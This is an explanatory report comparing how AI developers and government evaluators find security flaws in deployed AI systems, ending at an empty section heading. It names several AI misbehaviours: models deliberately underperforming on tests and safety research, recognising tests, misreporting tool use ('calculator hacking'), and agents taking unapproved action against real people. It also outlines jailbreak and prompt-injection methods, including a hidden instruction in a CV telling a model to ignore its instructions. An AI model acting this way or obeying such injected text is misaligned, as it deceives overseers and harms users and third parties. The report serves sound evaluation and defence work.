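# Developers and Government Evaluators: Who Finds the Security Flaws in Deployed AI Systems

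## What is a security flaw in a deployed AI system, and who looks for one?

A security flaw, or vulnerability, in an AI system is a weakness that lets someone make the system do what its developer meant to prevent, or that lets the system itself cause a breach. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software for customers. They test these systems for security flaws before and after release. Governments, beginning with Britain and the United States, have run their own tests since 2023, and academics, hobbyists and hired firms also look for flaws. How much each of them finds depends on their skill, their money and which parts of the system they can see.

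### The layers of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is a model in use together with its safeguards, tools, product software and monitoring. The model is a huge set of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output, and customers rarely use it on its own. Some deployed systems are open to the public, while others are open only to selected partners or the developer's own staff.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections that an imaginary developer might build. Users must prove their identity to open an account. When a user sends a request, a classifier, a separate model that looks for dangerous content, either blocks it or passes it to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. A second classifier then checks the request and the answer together before the user sees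 anything. The developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep triggering blocks, and in the worst cases staff report the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders who report ways round these defences, and retrains the model and the classifiers on new attacks every 24 hours. Most products also include ordinary software around the model, such as a website or app, and often tools that the model can operate, such as a web browser or a mailbox.

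Each layer has different weaknesses. Refusal training may not carry over to a language that was rare in the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also got past it just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A classifier can miss a disguised request or block a chemist's legitimate one. The product software may contain bugs or give the model access to more files than its task needs. A banned user can try to return under another name, and monitoring catches only the patterns that someone thought to look for.

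Developers stack the layers so that one stops what another lets through. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together block the way. This works as long as the holes are in different places. If one disguise gets past both the classifier and the model behind it, the second layer adds no protection against that disguise.

### Four kinds of flaw

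A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes how four testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon in spring 2026. The chatbot refused. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. Testers prize universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure that rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions, and that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. Someone without expertise can therefore use a universal jailbreak even if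 finding it took an expert.

Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden text in theirs telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. David C gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Programmers can prevent this by having the database engine keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary. It treats the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one continuous text and predicts the next fragment. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He advises them to limit the damage by giving a model that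 reads a stranger's email no more privileges than they would give the stranger. The potential damage is greater with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Security researchers call it agent hijacking when injected instructions take over an agent.

AI products also have the same kinds of bugs as other software. In 2021, a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, could let an attacker take total control of a machine by changing a few bytes of incoming data. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses this case to argue that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing. Attackers can also combine conventional flaws with ones specific to AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, broke into OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by chaining conventional flaws with agent hijacking.

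The fourth kind of flaw can cause harm without an attacker. Software has had such flaws for decades. Spring and Bawa give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could run operations in the wrong order, which caused several deaths. An AI agent can go further because it chooses its own steps. UK AISI disclosed that in 2026, during its routine test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. The wider definition of security, which covers these cases, is more useful here because the owner of a computer that an agent has entered has a security problem whatever the agent's instructions were. NIST, the US standards agency, reserves "security" for resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts, so one could instead class these cases as safety problems.

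### Flaws and dangerous capabilities

Much of what evaluators publish describes what a model can do rather than flaws in its security. In 2026 UK AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Around the same time, its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The Star reported both results, but only the second is a security flaw. The first is a capability that a company's own defenders might also find useful.

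Developers build their arguments for release on this difference. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows a developer to argue either that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, or that red teaming has shown how hard the safeguards make that capability to reach. To measure capability, testers want a helpful-only model, one with its refusals removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do. To measure safeguards, they need the system as customers will use it. UK AISI evaluates both, and its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The seriousness of a safeguard flaw depends on the capability behind it. A jailbreak that yields only information found in any library does little harm, but the same jailbreak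 becomes more serious with each stronger model.

A single test can bear on both questions. DualChem, developed by Scale AI in partnership with CAISI, is a set of 600 "dual-use" chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time, which is a finding about capability. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models also usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Whether that second result reveals a flaw depends on which of those questions the developer meant the model to refuse.

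### What testing can reveal

A capability evaluation gives a model fixed tasks and scores the results. The score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models sometimes underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and that some now recognise a test and behave differently in it. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model reaches the right answer by a shortcut. UK AISI found that measured capability also changes when an agent is allowed more computing power.

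Red teaming tests a system by attacking it. The testers adapt to the system as they go, dropping attacks that fail and building on those that nearly work. Spring and Bawa reserve the term for tests by third parties, but companies also use it for their own. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, and the developer can repeat it and try to fix the cause. An unsuccessful campaign is much harder to interpret, because the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they get. Google DeepMind therefore proposes to give its red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, and to keep the team separate from the people who built those defences, who may share the same blind spots.

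Monitoring a system in use is the only one of these methods that shows what real attackers try, including things no tester thought of. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal one early. But monitoring provides evidence only once the system is already in use, and an attack that looks like ordinary work may go unnoticed.

Testing cannot show that a system has no flaws left, because an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways and a test covers only a sample of them. If 1,000 independent attempts, drawn at random from all the ways of asking, all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, about 3,000 of a million random attempts would succeed, and real attackers do better than random attempts.

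Spring and Bawa give a deeper reason, Rice's theorem, which applies to all software. No general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, but for language models the more immediate obstacle is that nobody has a precise description of "harmful help" to prove anything about. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They warn against concluding that the risk is low because a red team did not find the behaviour, especially if the team had little access or time.

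Testers can estimate how much effort an attack takes. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, experts write a set of harmful requests, each member of a red team tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Account bans would keep interrupting the red team, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the hours spent. The developer then uses the curve to model how many would-be attackers would give up. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, but the method covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it works only if the red team is more skilled than they are and the requests resemble real ones. The estimate also becomes less accurate as more people attack the system, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer repeat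 the tests throughout deployment.

### The searchers

Developers have full access to the system, including the model's internals, the helpful-only version, the classifiers, and the telemetry (logs, flags and bans). They also know what problems came up in training, and they keep much of this knowledge private. If a model runs only on their servers, only they can fix its flaws. But their incentives are mixed, because some of the harm from a flaw falls on people who are not customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing may fall behind one that does not.

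Government evaluators are public bodies with technical staff that test AI systems, whether or not they have legal powers. UK AISI has no legal powers over companies and works with them by agreement. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives its red team two purposes, to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, and it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and excluded bias and freedom of speech from the remit. However, the minister in charge, Peter Kyle, said that the work would not change.

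The American counterpart began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, and in April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented this as a turn away from regulation but kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, and the heading of its web page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its list of tasks has barely changed, except that "SI" replaces "AI". The centre is much smaller than UK AISI. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed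 similar institutes.

Independent researchers work at universities, at non-profits or on their own. Most have what testers call black-box access, meaning they use a product through its inputs and outputs, as any customer would. But anyone can examine the parameters of an open-weight model without asking, because its developer publishes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find jailbreaks and that companies can usually fix one once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them.

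Auditors are paid under contract to examine a system or the company behind it. An audit may include attacks on the model, or it may check whether the company followed its own procedures. A company can pass the second kind of audit without anyone having looked for a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of developers' safety frameworks. Private and government work can overlap, as in DualChem, where a private company developed the test and CAISI chose the subject.

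### What "finding more" could mean

The number of published flaws is a poor guide to whether developers or governments find more. One universal jailbreak can be listed as a single flaw or as hundreds of successful prompts. The lists are also incomplete, so a longer one may only reflect a greater willingness to publish. Developers disclose what they choose, UK AISI keeps much of its research private, and CAISI has stopped publishing its own, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

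One can instead compare testers by how serious their findings are. By that standard, remote control of a customer's session outweighs any number of rude answers, and a small team with a few serious findings could rank above a large one. One can also compare testers by how early they find flaws, whether before release or at least before an attacker does. By that standard, the date a tester gets access may matter more than the tester's talent.

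The hardest version of the question is who finds flaws that nobody else would have found. Good evidence would be a case where the developer had already tested the same part of the system, missed the flaw, and fixed it only after an outsider reported it. Even then, the developer might have found it a week later. Customers have no reason to care who finds a flaw first, as long as someone finds it in time. But for a government deciding whether to pay for its own evaluator, this is probably the most important version of the question.

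## How do developers test their own systems, and how well does it work?

The leading AI developers take roughly the same steps with each new model. They decide which harms to guard against, test whether the model could cause them, build safeguards, attack those safeguards, decide whether to release it, and fix what goes wrong afterwards. They describe much of this in system cards, long reports on testing that they publish alongside a model.

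Anthropic's Claude Fable series is a useful example because the company released three versions between June and November 2026, and the first went offline within days. The latest, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are looser. Someone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would therefore have roughly the access that Anthropic gives only to customers it has checked.

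### Threat models and capability tests

A threat model sets out who or what might cause a harm, and by which steps. Anthropic ties its threat models to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. These cover attackers who want biological or chemical weapons, a model that acts against its developer's wishes, and a model that greatly speeds up AI research. The company then sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which it should reassess the protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about a misbehaving model into a series of claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might have more hidden ability, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

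To test Mythos 5.2 against its biology threshold, Anthropic had people use the model on two research scenarios, with 16 participants in each. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

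The time savings are based on opinions about how long the work would have taken without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who did not have it. The teams also had trouble with the product and tools around the model, so someone with a better set-up might get more out of it. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. This is a serious complaint because, without a fail mark set in advance, the verdict depends on who reads the results, and each model can pass because it is only a little more capable than the last.

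### Building safeguards and attacking them

When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, they often pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also states that the company keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI also layers its protections. For GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, it lists refusal training, classifiers and the later detection of misuse in its records. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It had also improved its defences against universal jailbreaks that its own automated red teaming had found. In-house testing can therefore uncover some of the most serious flaws without outside help.

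Anthropic published figures on how well the safeguards in the first version of Fable, released on 9 June, withstood attack. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked for a particular task. That averages about 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts must have been automated or very brief, and hours are a better measure of the effort than attempts.

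Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5, which tried to get the model to perform offensive hacking tasks over 400 turns and could backtrack whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking, and said it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. The tenfold drop is an improvement even on simple tasks, but at a 5.4% success rate, thirteen independent attempts have a better than even chance of producing at least one success, so a developer still needs monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

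The year before, OpenAI had spent more hours on a narrower subject, its safeguards against biological misuse. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. UK AISI examined the same safeguards that summer, with unusually deep access, and its work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. These suggest that hours are a poor measure of how widely a team has searched, since testers with similar training and instructions may keep trying the same things. The two efforts probably overlapped, however, so the reports do not prove that the 5,000 hours of testing had missed the flaws.

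According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked, then tested the model with its newest automated attackers. Based on the results, OpenAI considers Astra much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but acknowledges that an absence of failures does not establish reliability. Rerunning old attacks protects against the return of known flaws, a common problem in software. Finding new flaws depends on the inventiveness of automated attackers that OpenAI built itself.

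### The decision to release

Commercial timing influenced the first Fable's safeguards. Anthropic wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", so it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Conservative tuning is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because customers can complain about needless refusals and the company can loosen the safeguards later. It does less against attacks that the classifier fails to recognise at all, and finding those takes time.

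According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first system that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown vulnerabilities in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released Astra with tighter restrictions, including stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model, and monitoring.

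Executives make the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve developers' published policies. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, but the company's leaders could decide without the group, and the board could reverse their decision.

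OpenAI's 2025 policy also committed the company to halting further development at the Critical level if it lacked adequate safeguards. However, Stelling and colleagues found that the policy described the necessary security measures in detail only for the lower "High" level. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking whether OpenAI had the protections needed to release a Critical model.

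### Repairs after release

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that the company changed its safeguards on using the model for AI development within two days of release. On 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, customers lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government issued an export-control directive. The cause was a jailbreak. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), an aggregated news item, credits researchers at Amazon with finding it.

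Fable was back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure covers only this one technique. The episode is the clearest evidence in the Fable series of the limits of testing before release. Anthropic had run its own attacks and a bounty with 100,000 attempts, yet three days after launch the government considered an outsider's jailbreak serious enough to restrict the model. Only Anthropic could repair the system, however, and it did so in less than three weeks.

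Part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic argued afterwards that the industry needed a common standard, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it affects, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic published its own version and asked for criticism. A common scale would help companies and governments discuss severity in the same terms. But if developers alone write it, they also influence which of their own flaws count as severe.

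Anthropic has since had to loosen safeguards that blocked too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic judged most of what the original setting blocked to be harmless. Loosening a safeguard also changes what an attacker can reach, so the company has to repeat some of its earlier tests.

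The next version, Fable 5.1, followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no jailbreak of critical severity, but that does not show how many less severe ones the testers found. The safeguards also continued to block some legitimate work. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic still invites affected teams to apply for adjusted safeguards.

### What companies commit to in writing

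Frontier safety frameworks, the policies that Stelling and colleagues studied, set out what a company undertakes to do for every model, while system cards describe what it did for one. Twelve developers published a framework after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company.

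A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% on one it covered with important gaps, and 100% on one where it met the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

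Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so some companies scored low partly because they chose to promise less than a competitor already had. The criteria on outside checks and disclosure matter most for self-testing.

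| What the framework commits the company to | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Outsiders repeat the capability evaluations | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI 25%, G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| The company discloses its evaluation results | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI 64%, Microsoft 64% |
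| Outside evaluators can report without interference | All twelve companies 0% |

A company can publish a lot about its tests without letting anyone repeat them, and readers then have to trust its account. The arrangement in the last row of the table is worse because the company can suppress the evaluator's report, so even an evaluator with good access may tell the public nothing.

Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None described a process for finding unforeseen kinds of risk, and nine of the twelve scored zero for this. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Some promises also became weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but it had dropped this commitment by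 August.

These scores measure what companies wrote, but a company may do more or less than it wrote. OpenAI scored only 25% for outside verification of its safeguards, yet in 2025 it gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes and helpful-only models. In contrast, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) despite having promised to share its evaluation results. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers the policies of 2025, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026, removing its promise to pause development unilaterally. The findings are better evidence of how little the companies had committed to accepting outside checks than of how well any of them tests.

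### The case for leaving most testing to developers

Developers can test a model earlier than anyone else, while it is still training, when a flaw may be easier to fix and cannot yet hurt a customer. They can build a safeguard, attack it, retrain the classifier and repeat the same attack the next day. Outsiders usually get access after most decisions about the model and its safeguards are final. UK AISI could follow this cycle with OpenAI in 2025 only because OpenAI supplied the prototypes, made special test versions and changed the safeguards between rounds.

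Developers can also test at a scale that few outside teams could match, such as spending 5,000 hours on one type of misuse or running automated attackers against every new version. In one of the best in-house results, successful attacks fell from 56.6% on Opus 4.8 to 5.4% on Fable 5. Published findings may understate how much developers discover, because a flaw that a company finds and fixes before release rarely becomes news.

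When someone else finds a flaw, the developer still has to fix it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A company that knows its own system well can find the cause quickly and check that the fix has not broken something else. A government that took over most of the testing would have to build the same knowledge, and would still rely on the company's engineers to fix what it found.

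Finally, a dangerous failure can lead to lawsuits and lose a developer customers and the trust of governments. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of access to its leading product over one jailbreak, which is a much stronger lesson than a bad score in a report. Companies that expect such losses have good reason to pay for thorough testing even if nobody requires it.

### The case that self-testing is not enough

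However, a company bears all of its losses from delay but only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $100 million in sales and prevent $300 million of expected harm, of which $50 million would fall on the developer. The extra month would be well worth it for society but would leave the developer $50 million worse off, so even an honest and competent developer can stop testing too soon. Lawsuits and government action make the developer bear more of the harm, but only if someone can trace the harm back to it.

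Competition shortens the time further. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. Fitting 5,000 hours of testing into ten weeks would take about a dozen people working full time. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied let a company consider what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released something equally dangerous without them, reasoning that Anthropic would add little to the overall risk. The company promised to acknowledge that overall risk openly and to press the US government to act. But if every company reasons this way, they could all lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

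Developers' tests also suffer from shared assumptions, which more time would not fix. The same company writes the threat model, designs the safeguards and chooses the attacks, so a harm missing from the threat model may also be missing from the other two. Separate teams help, but they have often read the same documents and learned the same methods. Automation can make this worse when a developer uses its own models to check its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for instance, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

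A company also judges its own results, using thresholds that it sets and can change. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, but a company also benefits from raising its own thresholds.

Days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz strongly disputes that decision. He may be wrong, but the people who made it had a conflict of interest, because they work for Anthropic and the company was waiting for their decision to release the model.

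The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The first is about who can find and fix the most flaws, where developers have a large advantage, and the second is about whether anyone else can believe developers who say they have looked hard enough. A developer could largely address the second by letting outsiders repeat its most important tests and publish the results without its approval. This would be far less burdensome than handing over all its testing, but in 2025 none of the twelve companies had promised to do it.

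## What do developers know that governments do not?

Even a government team with excellent hackers and permission to attack a system can start out knowing far less about it than the people who built it. Bengio and colleagues expect this gap to remain a problem for policymakers even if the science of testing improves. Some of the missing information would help testers decide where to look for flaws, and some would show how often a flaw occurs once millions of people use the system.

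### Training data and internal test results

A model's training data strongly affects what it can do. The developer knows whether the data included papers on dangerous viruses, for example, and may have estimated how many got past its filters. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A tester who knew what the developer had filtered out could check whether the filtering had worked. Without that information, the tester has to try one topic after another, and may not be able to tell whether the model answered poorly because it lacked the knowledge or because it was refusing.

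*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a CAISI report, mentions an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. A model with a hidden objective can answer most questions normally, so an outsider has to happen to ask one that reveals the objective, whereas the training data may reveal it directly.

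Developers also have the records of their own tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little of this an outsider may get. OpenAI assured METR's evaluators that their findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is useful, but it does not show which attacks OpenAI had tried or which had nearly worked. Full transcripts would let outsiders build on the near misses and avoid repeating the rest. They would also expose misleading results. For instance, a company might report only scores obtained with the safeguards switched on, which make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

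### Safeguard design and known flaws

When a system blocks a request, the user usually sees only a refusal, but the developer can see which layer blocked it and by how much. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.8. It would block attacks scoring 0.95 and 0.81, but the second almost succeeded. A tester who can see the scores will try variations on the second attack. Without the scores, the two failures look the same. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI this kind of information for joint tests in 2025, but most outside testers work without it.

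Developers also learn of flaws from their own staff, bug reports, customers' complaints and outside researchers. With a list of these flaws, testers could avoid rediscovering them and check whether the repairs hold. A fix that recognises one wording of a jailbreak, for example, may miss the same trick in another language. But testers who have the list might spend all their time on variations of known flaws, so it may be best to let them work without it for the first few days.

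Such information could make testers much more likely to find a flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing a certain flaw. In 500 attempts, testers would find it about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999^500). If inside information raised the chance per attempt to 1%, they would find it about 99% of the time. Without the information, they would need about 4,600 attempts to reach 99%.

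Information can also make up for a lack of time. At 25 attempts a day, uninformed testers would need 20 working days to make 500 attempts, and they would find the flaw 39% of the time. Testers with the information would find it 72% of the time after five days and 125 attempts. These figures assume that the information makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed and that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because good testers learn from their failures.

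### Unreleased models

Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Staff may use these systems for real work, so a flaw can do damage before release. In an OpenAI study of this risk, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 records of the company's employees working with its coding agent, Codex, to forecast how a newer model would behave in the same job.

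A government cannot run such a test unless the developer gives it access. It also cannot realistically build a comparable model to practise on, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A government that first sees a model shortly before release also has little time to write tests for abilities it did not expect.

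### What telemetry adds

Williams and colleagues also measured how much records of real use help predict a new model's behaviour. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers compared their forecasts with its actual behaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

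Forecasts based on recent company data were off by an average factor of 1.75. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average factor rose to 2.44. If some misbehaviour actually occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of average size would put the forecast at about 6 or 18 with company data, and at about 4 or 24 with WildChat.

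Outsiders can therefore recover much of this information from public data, at least for ordinary chat. But WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers did not test a public substitute for records of agents at work. Those records are harder to imitate because an agent's next step depends on files and websites outside the conversation.

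Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, testers who have to write their own prompts may overestimate how well the model behaves in real use.

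Even with this data, one of OpenAI's predictions was far too low. Some of its models did what the researchers call "calculator hacking", using the web browser to do sums while acting as if they had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

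Telemetry matters most for rare flaws. Suppose a flaw appears once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 1% chance of triggering it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day produces about 100 cases daily. Someone still has to recognise those cases. If a monitor catches 90 of the 100 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, reviewers will receive about 100,000 alerts a day, of which 90 are real.

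Statistical methods can predict the results of a large test from those of a small one. A prompt that fails once might still work on, say, one try in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this probability, *p*, for each of several hundred prompts and converts it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Under the method's assumptions, the highest score in a set of prompts grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 adds about as much to the top score as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The paper fits the line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extends it to predict the highest score in a larger set.

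Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is impressive for a test one hundredth of the size, but the method assumes that the test prompts resemble those people will really use and that attackers do not adapt. Developers can check the first assumption against their usage data. Most of the experiments also used the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next fragment of text. Without those, a tester has to send each prompt many times.

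Engineers need examples of a rare behaviour to study and fix it, and producing those examples is a separate problem. The benchmark *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples on demand. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, in which engineers sample replies until some show the behaviour and then fine-tune the model (train it further) on those replies. An outsider often cannot do even this, because it requires many samples and permission to fine-tune the model.

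### The espionage campaign of September 2025

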